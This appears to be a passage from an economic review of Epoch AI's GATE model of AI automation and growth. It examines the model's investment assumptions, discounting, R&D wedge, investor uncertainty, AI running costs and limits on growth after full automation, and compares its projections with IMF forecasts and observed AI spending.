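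Matthew Barnett, who contributed to GATE, argues in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* that remote and non-remote work are probably easy to substitute for each other, which would make bottlenecks weaker. He estimates that automating all remote work would double the size of the economy on his most conservative assumptions, and expand it more than tenfold in a scenario he finds more likely. GATE does not allow elasticities of substitution above 1, which would remove the ceiling.

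*Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that today's overall elasticity can't show whether there is a bottleneck. In an invented example, doctors at a clinic see 100 patients a day, half of them by video, and every patient needs a blood test. The laboratory can do 200 tests a day. At present, video appointments can replace in-person visits one for one, so the two look like perfect substitutes. If AI offers 10,000 video appointments a day, the clinic can still treat only 200 patients. Data from before the change would not have shown this limit.

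The objection also applies to GATE, because estimates from an economy in which people do most of the work may be a poor guide to one in which they do a tenth of it. The error could be in either direction, since firms facing a severe shortage of one kind of labour would also have a strong reason to redesign their products to need less of it.

Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE leaves out important bottlenecks, but say that adding more of them to lower its projected growth risks forcing the model to produce a result chosen in advance. They add that some critics think the projected growth is too high and others too low, and that GATE also omits gains in general productivity, which would make growth faster. They conclude that it is hard to justify near-certainty in either direction, such as putting the chance of growth above 30% a year this century below 1%.

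That is a fair answer to someone who is certain that bottlenecks rule out explosive growth, but a weaker one to someone who expects automation to be slow. In GATE, the automatable share depends on compute alone, so no value of $\rho$ can stop AI from becoming able to do the next task. Simulations that vary only $\rho$ test how much the remaining human tasks hold back output, but not how long those tasks will still need humans.

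## Investment behaviour

The substitution parameter, the movement of workers and most other economic inputs can affect the automation dates only by changing how much the planner invests. In the default run, the planner invests about a quarter of world output in AI in 2025, roughly 70 times what the world appears to have spent. GATE's two optional settings for making investors more cautious close less than half of this gap, even when used together.

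### Why the planner spends so early

Potlogea and Ho explain the early spending by noting that people worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year from work. AI that can do every task would capture much of that value, so enormous sums spent now can pay off if they bring full automation forward.

The planner represents everyone, so it captures the extra output from adding AI labour to human labour, but gains nothing when income passes from workers to the owners of AI. With capital fixed, doubling effective labour raises output by 57%, or about 63 trillion dollars a year. Fifty trillion is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for the early gains, though later gains can be much larger.

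The planner can also easily fund its first-year spending on AI. Epoch AI puts world saving at about 27% of output, slightly more than that spending. If the planner stopped investing in ordinary capital for a year, 6.5% of the world's buildings and machines would wear out, but output would fall by only about 2%.

At GATE's starting values, the planner has a reason to cut investment in ordinary capital even without AI. An extra dollar of this capital produces 8.6 cents a year and loses 6.5 cents to wear, for a net return of 2.1%, well below the 5% rate at which the planner discounts the future. This helps explain why, in Epoch AI's early runs, the planner moved so much money out of ordinary capital before AI had produced much.

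### Discounting and risk aversion

Suppose the household gives up a dollar of consumption, invests it at a yearly return $r$, and consumes the proceeds slightly later. Under the best plan, this swap leaves the household neither better nor worse off, since otherwise the planner would change the plan. With GATE's welfare function, that condition gives

$$\frac{\dot c}{c} = \frac{r-\beta}{\eta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of consumption per person. If $r$ is 50%, consumption grows 31% a year at the default values, and 15% a year if $\eta$ is 3. Raising $\beta$ from 3% to 7%, its full range, only lowers growth from 32% to 30%.

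Fast growth in consumption means consuming little now and a lot later, which requires heavy investment at the start. A higher $\eta$ flattens the consumption path because the household cares less about extra consumption in years when it will be rich anyway, so the planner lets it consume more today.

A second calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose consumption stays at today's level for nine years and then jumps permanently, either tenfold or a hundredfold. For each jump, the table gives the largest share of the first year's consumption that the planner would give up to have the jump a year earlier.

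| $\eta$ | Consumption growth if $r$ is 50% | Sacrifice for a tenfold jump | Sacrifice for a hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 79% | 96% |
| 1.45 | 31% | 56% | 65% |
| 3 | 15% | 23% | 23% |
| 6 | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |

The world consumes about 80 trillion dollars a year if it saves 27% of output, so the default planner would give up 45 trillion dollars to gain one year. This makes spending 25 trillion on AI unsurprising. At an $\eta$ of 3 or more, the size of the boom hardly affects the sacrifice, because the household gains almost no utility from the extra wealth. The discount rate again matters less: the sacrifice for a tenfold jump is 60% if $\beta$ is 3% and 51% if it is 7%.

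A higher $\eta$ should therefore reduce early investment and delay automation, though probably not by much. If chip spending fell in proportion to the sacrifice, raising $\eta$ from 1.45 to 3 would leave the world with at most 0.4 OOMs fewer chips, or about five months of growth at the middle rate of 0.93 OOMs a year. If $\eta$ were 6, the delay would be about ten months. Adjustment costs would shrink both delays. The planner would still have good reason to move existing chips from running AI to training it, since the household would give up very little.

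Epoch AI's evidence for $\eta$ comes mainly from a 2015 meta-analysis by Havránek and colleagues, who collected 2,735 estimates of how readily people shift consumption over time. The average for the United States corresponds to an $\eta$ of 1.7. Epoch AI chose a lower value because people in richer countries shift consumption more readily, and GATE's household gets rich quickly. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, three doublings of income would lower $\eta$ to about 1. But GATE keeps $\eta$ constant during a run, so on this evidence the planner may invest too little once growth accelerates.

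As evidence for $\beta$, Epoch AI cites the discount rates of 3–7% that governments use to evaluate public projects. Such rates normally apply to future dollars and already allow for people being richer later. GATE applies $\beta$ to future welfare and allows for people being richer through $\eta$, so using these rates for $\beta$ counts the same effect twice. If the right rate for dollars is 5% and consumption per person grows 2% a year, the rule above gives a $\beta$ of 2.1%, which is below the permitted range. The dates probably depend little on $\beta$.

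### The R&D wedge

The R&D wedge, $\xi$, represents the benefits of research that go to competitors and customers instead of the company that pays for it. When the wedge is on, the planner treats each dollar of research spending as only $1/\xi$ dollars. The wedge applies to research on chips and algorithms, but not to buying chips.

Epoch AI describes the wedge in two conflicting ways. According to *GATE*, the planner underestimates the returns to research, plans the entire run once on that basis, and keeps to the plan even as research turns out better than expected. In the documentation, Epoch AI writes that the wedge also lowers the benefits to society, so that research really is less productive, and calls this conservative.

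With $\lambda$ at 0.14 in the growth law, treating a dollar as an eighth of a dollar lowers the apparent effect of research by only 25%, because $8^{-0.14}$ is 0.75. If the value of faster progress stays the same, the planner then cuts research spending by 29%. If software efficiency would otherwise have grown 70% a year, it grows 67% in the paper's version and 50% in the documentation's version. Starting from the middle growth rate, this delays full automation by about one month in the paper's version and seven months in the documentation's.

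Users can check which version the sandbox uses by running it with the wedge on and off and comparing software growth at the same level of research spending. If growth is about a quarter lower with the wedge on, the sandbox follows the documentation.

Both publications also print a formula that does the opposite of what Epoch AI intends. They give the effect of an extra research dollar as proportional to $(I/\xi)^{\lambda-1}$. Since $\lambda-1$ is negative, a wedge of 8 would make that dollar appear six times as effective, and the planner would spend eight times as much on research. The formula is probably missing a final division by $\xi$, which would produce the 25% reduction above.

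The wedge also can't represent overinvestment in research, since its permitted values, from 2 to 20, all discourage research. Golub doubts that the world has too little AI research, because companies ignore the harm AI may do as well as the benefits that go to others. In a winner-take-all market, they may also overinvest to secure a future monopoly. Fradkin guesses that companies' failure to capture the benefits is the stronger effect, while Benzell worries more about laboratories duplicating one another's work.

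### Investor uncertainty

By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The uncertainty setting replaces this knowledge with a list of possible ceilings on automation, each with a probability. The possible automation curves are identical until they reach their ceilings, so the planner can rule out a ceiling only when automation passes it.

In the documentation's example, investors initially assign a 50% chance to AI being able to do at most half of all tasks, 30% to at most 80%, and 20% to all of them. Once AI can do more than half, investors rule out the first possibility. In the example, they divide its 50% equally between the other two, which rise to 55% and 45%.

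The formula in *GATE* gives a different result. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so the probability of an 80% ceiling rises from 30% to 60%, and that of full automation rises from 20% to 40%. This is the standard rule for updating beliefs, and it keeps the 80% ceiling one and a half times as likely as full automation. That ratio should not change in this example, because AI would pass the halfway point in both cases.

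Here the difference is only 5 percentage points, but it can be larger. If the initial chances were 50%, 45% and 5%, equal division would raise the chance of full automation from 5% to 30%, while the standard rule would raise it to 10%. Equal division favours the less likely outcomes, so when full automation starts as one of them, the planner overestimates its chance and probably invests too much.

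The setting covers only uncertainty about the ceiling, and the planner still knows $T$ and the FLOP gap exactly. The highest ceiling on the list always turns out to be the true one, so the true ceiling can be higher than investors in GATE expected but never lower.

### Epoch AI's runs with more cautious investors

Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and gave the planner even odds that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%. In their last run, they also prevented displaced workers from changing tasks.

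| Settings | AI investment in 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% of GWP, about $25 trillion | Can exceed 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks |
| R&D wedge | Barely changed | None |
| Wedge and uncertainty | About 15% of GWP | None |
| Wedge, uncertainty and no movement of workers | None reported | 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks; explosive around full automation |

The wedge probably has little effect because it is weak at the default $\lambda$ and doesn't apply to chips. Uncertainty has more effect, but even in this test's bad outcome, where automation stops at 30%, GATE's formulas allow output to rise by about half with fixed capital. A planner who faces equal odds of that outcome and full automation has plenty of reason to invest.

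Growth of 12% is similar to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. But this figure is weak evidence about the effect of uncertainty, because when AI can do 40% of tasks, it has already passed the 30% ceiling, so the planner is certain of full automation and invests accordingly. Most of the slowdown at that point probably comes from workers being unable to move.

A user could imitate cautious investors better by using more of the 20 ceilings that GATE permits, for example by setting them at 15%, 20%, 25% and so on, with most of the probability on the low ones. The planner would then gain confidence gradually.

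### Predictions against the record

Potlogea and Ho call the default run's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Both economists in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* put the chance of growth above 20% that year at around one in a thousand. Benzell kept his view after studying the model. He argued that even if AI could do all non-physical work immediately, there would be too little time to automate physical jobs or reinvest the gains.

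The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts much lower growth than GATE does. *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the IMF's October outlook has the world economy growing 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the 2025 figure as 3.5%. These rates include ordinary productivity improvements, which GATE leaves out, so the part of actual growth comparable to GATE's is even smaller.

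GATE's investment is just as far from estimates of actual spending. The model starts from chip spending of 200 billion dollars a year, based on what major AI companies spent in 2024. If that spending grew 70% a year, the recent growth rate of capital spending at the largest cloud companies, it reached about 340 billion dollars (0.3% of world output) in 2025 and 580 billion (0.5%) in 2026. The default planner invests 25 trillion dollars in 2025, about 74 times the estimate for that year. Even with the wedge and uncertainty, it invests nearly 50 times the estimate.

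These two failures are linked, because growth in 2027 depends on the planner having spent $25 trillion in 2025, and nobody spent that much. The world's slow growth is therefore evidence against GATE's account of investment, but much weaker evidence about its account of automation. Given the training runs that developers have actually done, the default settings imply that AI still can't do any new tasks, and therefore that there should be no AI boom yet. The IMF reportedly takes a similar view, that AI investment is already raising demand but it remains to be seen whether it will raise productivity.

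### Explanations for the investment gap

Potlogea and Ho don't know why GATE's planner invests so much more than real investors. One possibility is that the planner's level of investment is right and the world invests too little. They think the results are at least some reason to believe this, after allowing for the harm that AI development might do.

They also consider that companies capture only a small part of AI's benefits, but doubt that this is the full explanation because the wedge made so little difference. Their test is too weak to support that doubt. At the default $\lambda$, a wedge of 10 lowers the perceived effect of research by only 28%. The test also lets chip buyers keep the full benefit of their purchases, although competition may force them to pass most of it on to customers.

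Their other candidates are future regulation, punitive taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and psychological habits such as assuming that the future will resemble the present. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

If GATE's planner spends 10% of world output on chips in the first year, it pays $11 trillion for chips that would cost about $43 billion under slow expansion. This 250-fold difference comes from the model's adjustment-cost formula. A private investor who expected prices to fall that far would wait. The planner might accept the price because a year's delay costs the whole world so much, but no company bears that cost.

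Benzell objects to having a single planner at all, because countries disagree about where production should happen and how much to invest, and individuals save differently at different ages. Full automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital on an unprecedented scale. World saving would then depend on whether the new owners are patient or spend freely, which a model with a single average household can't represent. Fradkin is less critical but agrees that the approach is inadequate.

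Golub considers the planner an entirely reasonable starting point. Sufficiently complete markets would reach the planner's solution on their own, except for the benefits and harms of research that companies ignore. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model and expects that they could have large effects on timelines.

*GATE* argues that the planner's path could serve as a forecast if the most important markets are competitive. The paper also acknowledges a drawback, which is that without markets the model has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. Interest rates would be a useful check because the consumption rule links returns to growth. At the default values, growth of 20% a year in consumption per person goes with a return of 34%. Long-term borrowing costs for the governments of large rich economies have risen but are still far below 34%, so lenders evidently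 don't expect such a boom soon.

Epoch AI left the cautious settings off by default because it didn't want to steer the model towards a chosen result, which is also why it is reluctant to add more bottlenecks. This is a fair defence of GATE as a tool for exploring assumptions, but it doesn't make the default investment path more believable. Greenblatt instead criticised GATE's treatment of investment as potentially too cautious, asking whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories or even bypass the existing supply chain. In GATE, the cost of fast expansion follows the same formula however capable AI becomes.

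### Automation dates at observed spending

GATE's published equations allow a rough estimate of how much later full automation would come if investment followed the real world. Suppose that the planner spends $25 trillion a year on chips from 2025, while in a second world spending starts at $340 billion and grows 70% a year. The second world doesn't reach $25 trillion until around 2034. Yet under GATE's chip formula, the planner's lead in computing capacity peaks after four or five years at a factor of about nine, or 0.9 OOMs, and then shrinks.

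The planner has two other advantages. A research budget 100 times as large would improve algorithms by an extra 0.7 OOMs over ten years, and moving nearly all running compute into training adds 2.3 OOMs in the first year. The table shows how long the second world would need to make up each lead, at the middle growth rate and at the slow rate of 0.63 OOMs a year.

| Planner's advantage | Lead | Delay at the middle rate | Delay at the slow rate |
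|---|---|---|---|
| Chip spending of $25 trillion a year | 0.9 OOMs | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times the software research budget | 0.7 OOMs | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Existing chips moved into training | 2.3 OOMs | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| All three | 3.9 OOMs | 4.2 years | 6.2 years |

More than half of the delay comes from moving chips into training, which requires control of the world's chips more than it requires money. The recent build-out suggests that GATE's adjustment costs are too steep. If they are, the lead from chip spending would be larger. With no adjustment costs, that lead would start at 1.9 orders of magnitude.

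Realistic spending may not delay full automation past GATE's own dates. At the middle growth rate, which comes from real training runs, the default requirement for full automation would be met 8.9 years after early 2025, around the end of 2033. Benzell, speaking loosely, gave 2035 or 2040 as the default model's date. Both years are later than the trend implies, even though GATE's planner spends vastly more.

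The likely reason is that GATE adds a steep premium for fast expansion, so the planner gets far less computing power per dollar than real companies do. A user who lowered investment to realistic levels without also correcting the starting stock and the adjustment costs would probably get dates that are too late.

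## Growth near and after full automation

When AI first becomes able to do every task, output still depends on how many AI workers the planner can afford to run. Running AI on the last tasks is most expensive at that point, so people keep doing many of them for a while. Once running costs fall, the planner can expand every input except land, and growth depends on how fast it expands them.

### What an AI worker costs to run

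At the default settings, one AI worker on task $i$ needs

$$R_i=\max\left(1,\frac{f^{-1}(i)}{C_T}\right)^{2}\times 10^{15+9i}$$

eFLOP a year, a minimum cost of $10^{15}$ to $10^{24}$ multiplied by a penalty of up to $10^5$ on tasks that AI can do only by running for longer. At GATE's starting price, a worker on the easiest task needs a tenth of a cent's worth of chips. A worker on the hardest needs a million dollars' worth at minimum cost, and 100 billion with the full penalty.

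Epoch AI cites evidence for the two ends of this range but for no task in between. For character recognition, it assumes a program that reads 20 characters a second and uses about a million operations on each. For the hardest task, it raises its estimate of the brain's computation, $3\times10^{22}$ operations a year, by one to two orders of magnitude, because the brain is very efficient.

Suppose the planner wants to match the human workforce of 3.6 billion, spread evenly over all tasks at minimum cost. The compute needed each year is

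$$3.6\times10^{9}\int_0^1 10^{15+9i}\,di \approx 1.7\times10^{32}\ \text{eFLOP}.$$

The hardest tenth of tasks accounts for 87% of this total, so the total depends heavily on how much extra compute is needed to run the hardest task. Epoch AI allows values from 7 to 11 orders of magnitude, which give totals of $2.2\times10^{30}$ and $1.4\times10^{34}$ respectively.

Spreading workers evenly across tasks also wastes compute. At the default substitution parameter, the planner can get the same effective labour with about a tenth of the compute by putting fewer workers on the compute-intensive tasks.

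In GATE, more training makes hard tasks cheaper to run and never makes easy tasks more expensive. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub pointed out that the largest models generally cost the most per token (a token is a short piece of text). He suggested that a larger model might still be cheaper per task if it needs fewer tokens, and asked for an explicit argument. *GATE* acknowledges that a very large model may be wasteful for simple tasks, but Erdil and colleagues leave this out of the equations because they expect the effect to be small.

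### When AI can first do everything

The default training run for full automation uses $10^{34}$ eFLOP. If AI ran tasks with the minimum compute they require, that would be enough to match the human workforce for a year 57 times over. If $T$ is $10^{33}$, the training run uses only $10^{30.5}$ eFLOP, enough to match less than 2% of the workforce for a year.

The penalty makes the start harder in both cases. The next table assumes that the planner uses as much compute to run AI in the year after training as it used for the whole training run. This is reasonable because a run that grows almost tenfold a year does most of its computing in its last year. The lower two rows assume the default substitution parameter, free movement of workers and the best division of tasks between people and AI.

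| | $T=10^{33}$ | $T=10^{36.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training run at full automation | $10^{30.5}$ eFLOP | $10^{34}$ eFLOP |
| Human workforces it could match, at minimum cost | 0.02 | 57 |
| Share of tasks, the hardest ones, that people still do | 41% | 18% |
| Effective labour, relative to an economy without automation | 8 times | 53 times |

A low $T$ brings full automation forward, but the world then has less compute to make use of it. At the slow and middle growth rates used for training compute, 0.63 and 0.93 OOMs a year, going from $10^{30.5}$ to $1.7\times10^{32}$ takes two to three years. A test that measures only the date of full automation would not show this delay.

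In his review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt asked whether the compute for running AI matters. It does in GATE, where running AI for longer brings automation sooner, but the compute this requires can hold back growth for years afterwards.

Each tenfold increase in the training run cuts the compute needed to run the penalised tasks by a factor of up to 100, until the run reaches $T$. Under the published equations, the planner therefore has a strong reason to scale up training by another 2.5 orders of magnitude after full automation. Yet Epoch AI reports that training stops at full automation.

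If training stopped at that point, a unit of effective labour supplied by AI alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute as it does without penalties. Only better chips and algorithms could then make that labour cheaper. A user can check in the sandbox whether training stops when the automatable share reaches 100% or some years later.

Epoch AI gives the drop in training as an example of GATE's poor predictions for this period. In reality, training might remain valuable because it could produce AI that does things no person can do, but in GATE a more capable system can at most do a human task more cheaply.

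### Growth by accumulation

Full automation removes the limit that human tasks impose on output. At the default settings, doubling both AI labour and ordinary capital then doubles output. The planner can invest part of the extra output in doubling them again, so growth no longer needs more people or better technology.

Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula $Y=AK$, in which output is proportional to a stock that people can build. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a related result by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in which automation becomes extensive enough for machine inputs to be economically self-replicating. The paper also examines when the income from capital and artificial labour provides enough saving to pay for further automation. GATE doesn't have this saving constraint, since its planner can invest any part of world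 output regardless of who earns it.

Golub dislikes describing this as the accumulation of labour. An AI worker is a running copy of a program, which its owner can switch on or off. The things that accumulate are algorithms, software and specialised physical capital. *GATE* acknowledges that its "labour accumulation" is a metaphor, and the wording doesn't change the growth rate. But Golub's description makes it easier to see which costs matter, which for physical work should include the cost of robots.

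Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how cheap AI labour must be for accumulation alone to produce explosive growth. Their model has constant technology and invests a fixed share $s$ of output in AI workers and ordinary capital. Using US figures and ignoring wear, they found that growth exceeds 30% a year if the equipment for one AI worker costs no more than

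$$\bar c = 150{,}000\,s^{10/7}\ \text{dollars}.$$

Computing hardware that matches a human brain would cost an estimated 15,000 dollars, based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth. If the hardware wears out at about 30% a year, the economy would have to save around 40%. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Long investment delays lower growth only slightly.

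The calculation leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each, but say the price could fall considerably as production expands. At a saving rate of 27%, their formula sets the limit at about $23,000 per worker. If every AI worker needed $100,000 of equipment, the same model would give growth of about 11% a year. Chips and algorithms can improve a thousandfold without making a robot arm cheaper, so by leaving out robots, GATE probably exaggerates growth most after full automation, when computing is no longer the main cost of physical work.

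### What sets the rate

GATE's equations give a rough growth rate for an economy in which AI does all the work. Suppose chips are 10 times as good as in early 2025, algorithms are 100 times as good, and further training has removed the penalties. An AI worker then needs about $5 worth of chips on average, if the planner spreads the workers efficiently. If the world invests 27% of output, its present saving rate, and everything else keeps its default value, output, chips and ordinary capital all grow by about 156% a year.

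That number is implausible, and Epoch AI does not report it. It is useful only as a baseline for comparing inputs. Each row of the table changes one input and holds the saving rate at 27%, though GATE's planner would choose its own rate.

| Input | Lower setting | Growth | Higher setting | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share $\alpha$ | 0.2 | 247% | 0.6 | 53% |
| Combined efficiency of chips and algorithms | 100 times early 2025 | 72% | 10,000 times | 291% |
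| Steepness of chip adjustment costs | 3 | 242% | 5 | 110% |
| Chip adjustment timescale | 1 year | 237% | 4 years | 98% |
| Adjustment timescale, ordinary capital | 0.5 years | 163% | 2 years | 148% |
| Yearly wear of ordinary capital | 0.3% | 158% | 20% | 153% |

The capital share ($\alpha$) matters so much because AI labour becomes very cheap while buildings and machines don't. With ordinary capital fixed, ten times the labour raises output 6.3-fold if $\alpha$ is 0.2, but only 2.5-fold if it is 0.6. Epoch AI bases both the default of 0.35 and the range on Charles Jones's 2003 study of capital shares. Those shares come from economies in which people supplied nearly all the labour, so they may be a poor guide to a fully automated one.

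The frictions on ordinary capital hardly matter in comparison. Their formula in *GATE* is

$$I_K = I_k + \frac{a_K I_k^2}{2K},$$

where $I_K$ is what the planner spends, $I_k$ is the capital it gets, and $a_K$ is one year by default. Spending an amount equal to the whole capital stock in a year turns 73% of the money into capital, compared with 37% for chips.

The depreciation rate matters little for a similar reason. When the stock more than doubles every year, replacing 6.5% or even 20% of it takes a small share of total investment. In an economy growing 3% a year, raising depreciation from 6.5% to 20% would make a big difference.

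Better chips and algorithms raise the growth rate for as long as they keep improving. Once both reach their ceilings, the rate levels off, because a dollar of investment then always buys the same amount of labour. The ceilings therefore determine the eventual growth rate but don't stop growth. The default ceilings allow a combined improvement of 9 orders of magnitude, which gives growth of about 3,500% a year. The economy would have to build 35 new factories a year for each existing one, which is a good reason not to use GATE for that period.

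### Land and other fixed factors

Land and natural resources limit output in GATE only if a user raises $\mu$, the share of a factor that investment can't expand, above its default of zero. GATE sets the size of that factor at 1 trillion, but the value doesn't matter because the model adjusts productivity to match today's output.

With $\mu$ at 0.1, doubling AI labour and ordinary capital raises output only 1.87-fold, because the amount of land is fixed. Each further expansion produces less output per unit of equipment, while the equipment keeps wearing out at the same rate.

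In a hypothetical economy, AI already does all the work, technology is constant, and the share of output invested stays the same. Investment in the first year equals 60% of the stock of chips and machines, and 20% of the stock wears out each year.

| Size of the stock | New investment, as a share of the stock | Net growth of the stock | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 35% |
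| 10 times | 48% | 28% | 25% |
| 100 times | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 24% | 4% | 3% |
| 59,000 times | 20% | None | None |

Output is almost 20,000 times its original level by the time growth stops. A small fixed factor therefore does little to prevent explosive growth at first, but eventually ends it. With $\mu$ at 0.3, the top of the permitted range, the same economy stops growing at 13 times its original output.

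Erdil and Besiroglu accept that land or energy could be a bottleneck, but complain that people who use this to argue against explosive growth rarely show how much growth it would still allow. As the example shows, that amount depends heavily on $\mu$, for which Epoch AI offers no estimate beyond the default of zero.

Even the table may be too favourable, because GATE's production formula lets more machines partly make up for land, however scarce it becomes. If machines and land were harder to substitute for each other, output would have a hard ceiling, much like the one unautomated tasks impose before full automation.

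### Where the heat limit ends growth

Even with $\mu$ at zero, growth in GATE has to end when computing reaches the limit set by how much heat the Earth can shed. More chips then add almost no usable computing, and algorithms can also improve only up to a limit. Once both limits are reached, the supply of AI labour is fixed and only ordinary capital can grow.

Capital alone can't sustain growth. At the default capital share, doubling capital raises output by 27% but doubles the amount that wears out, so eventually all investment goes into replacements. General productivity doesn't add to growth because GATE keeps it constant, and population growth adds a negligible amount of labour.

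These limits still leave a lot of room for growth. If used efficiently, the computing available at the default heat limit and software ceiling would supply almost 90 billion times the effective labour of early 2025. If ordinary capital kept pace, output would rise by the same factor. Even the lowest permitted limits would allow a rise of about 190,000-fold. With algorithms 100 times as good, the default training run for full automation would need roughly $10^{32}$ operations. If the world's chips could perform that many operations a year and their capacity grew by 156% a year, they could reach the default heat limit in about 15 years.

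A heat limit that has little effect on the automation dates can determine growth a decade or two later, so a test of the limit needs to cover the later years of the run. World energy supply would constrain growth long before the default heat limit did, so the year in which a simulated boom ends is weak evidence of when a real one would end.

### The missing productivity growth

GATE keeps general productivity constant, which probably makes its growth figures too low. Erdil and colleagues made this choice because, according to *GATE*, letting research raise general productivity would produce hyperbolic growth under many settings. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising until output becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if one doubling of output takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output doubles infinitely many times within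 four years.

Unbounded consumption is hard to handle in a model that searches for the household's best plan. Erdil and colleagues add that they would probably have to include limits on energy, heat and raw materials to keep the model workable. At the default $\eta$, even infinite consumption brings only finite welfare, so the planner could still compare such plans in principle, though not at an $\eta$ of 1, the low end of the range. In either case, output that explodes between steps would be hard to handle in a program that works in yearly steps.

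The explosion comes from a second feedback loop. Erdil and Besiroglu describe it with two equations:

$$Y=AK^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{\dot A}{A}\propto A^{-\phi}I_A^{\lambda}.$$

Here $K$ includes AI workers as well as machines, $I_A$ is spending on research, and $\beta$ measures how much output rises when the economy expands $K$. More output pays for more equipment and also for more research, which makes all the equipment more productive. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

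$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi}+\beta>1.$$

For the US economy as a whole, they take an estimate of 0.32 for $\lambda/\phi$ from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This is much lower than the returns GATE uses for chips and algorithms, and it already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Hyperbolic growth then requires a $\beta$ above 0.68.

After full automation, $\beta$ is $1-\mu$ in GATE's terms, so it is 0.9 when $\mu$ is 0.1 and 0.7 when $\mu$ is 0.3. Because both values are above 0.68, a fixed factor that makes growth fade in GATE would not stop growth from accelerating in a model with productivity research, at any permitted value of $\mu$. When $\mu$ is 0.3, though, slightly lower returns to research would reverse this result.

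*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds the same divide in a model where firms automate tasks by collecting data. The economy behaves much like GATE after full automation when the productivity of capital is constant, but growth becomes explosive when that productivity rises with output, even with a small exponent.

Research also has bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews earlier work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which automated research could in principle lead to infinite growth, but sectors that are hard to improve hold growth back. It also reviews a newer model in which infinite growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This fits Jones and Tonetti's result that incomes become infinite unless some essential tasks always need people. GATE assumes that no such tasks remain, so within its own assumptions, the reason for leaving out research-driven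 productivity is convenience.

Another objection is that growth without better technology could exceed demand. A thousand times as many workers using today's methods would make a thousand times as many of today's goods, and people may not want that many. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this and expect explosive growth to be much harder if AI can't speed up research. But they reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times without new inventions. Their reply supports a large one-off expansion, but not the billionfold growth that GATE's default limits allow.

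In the conclusion of *GATE*, Erdil and colleagues list productivity research among their priorities for future work, partly to test whether growth levels off after full automation. Users can't currently settle this by changing inputs, because GATE has no setting that makes general productivity respond to AI.
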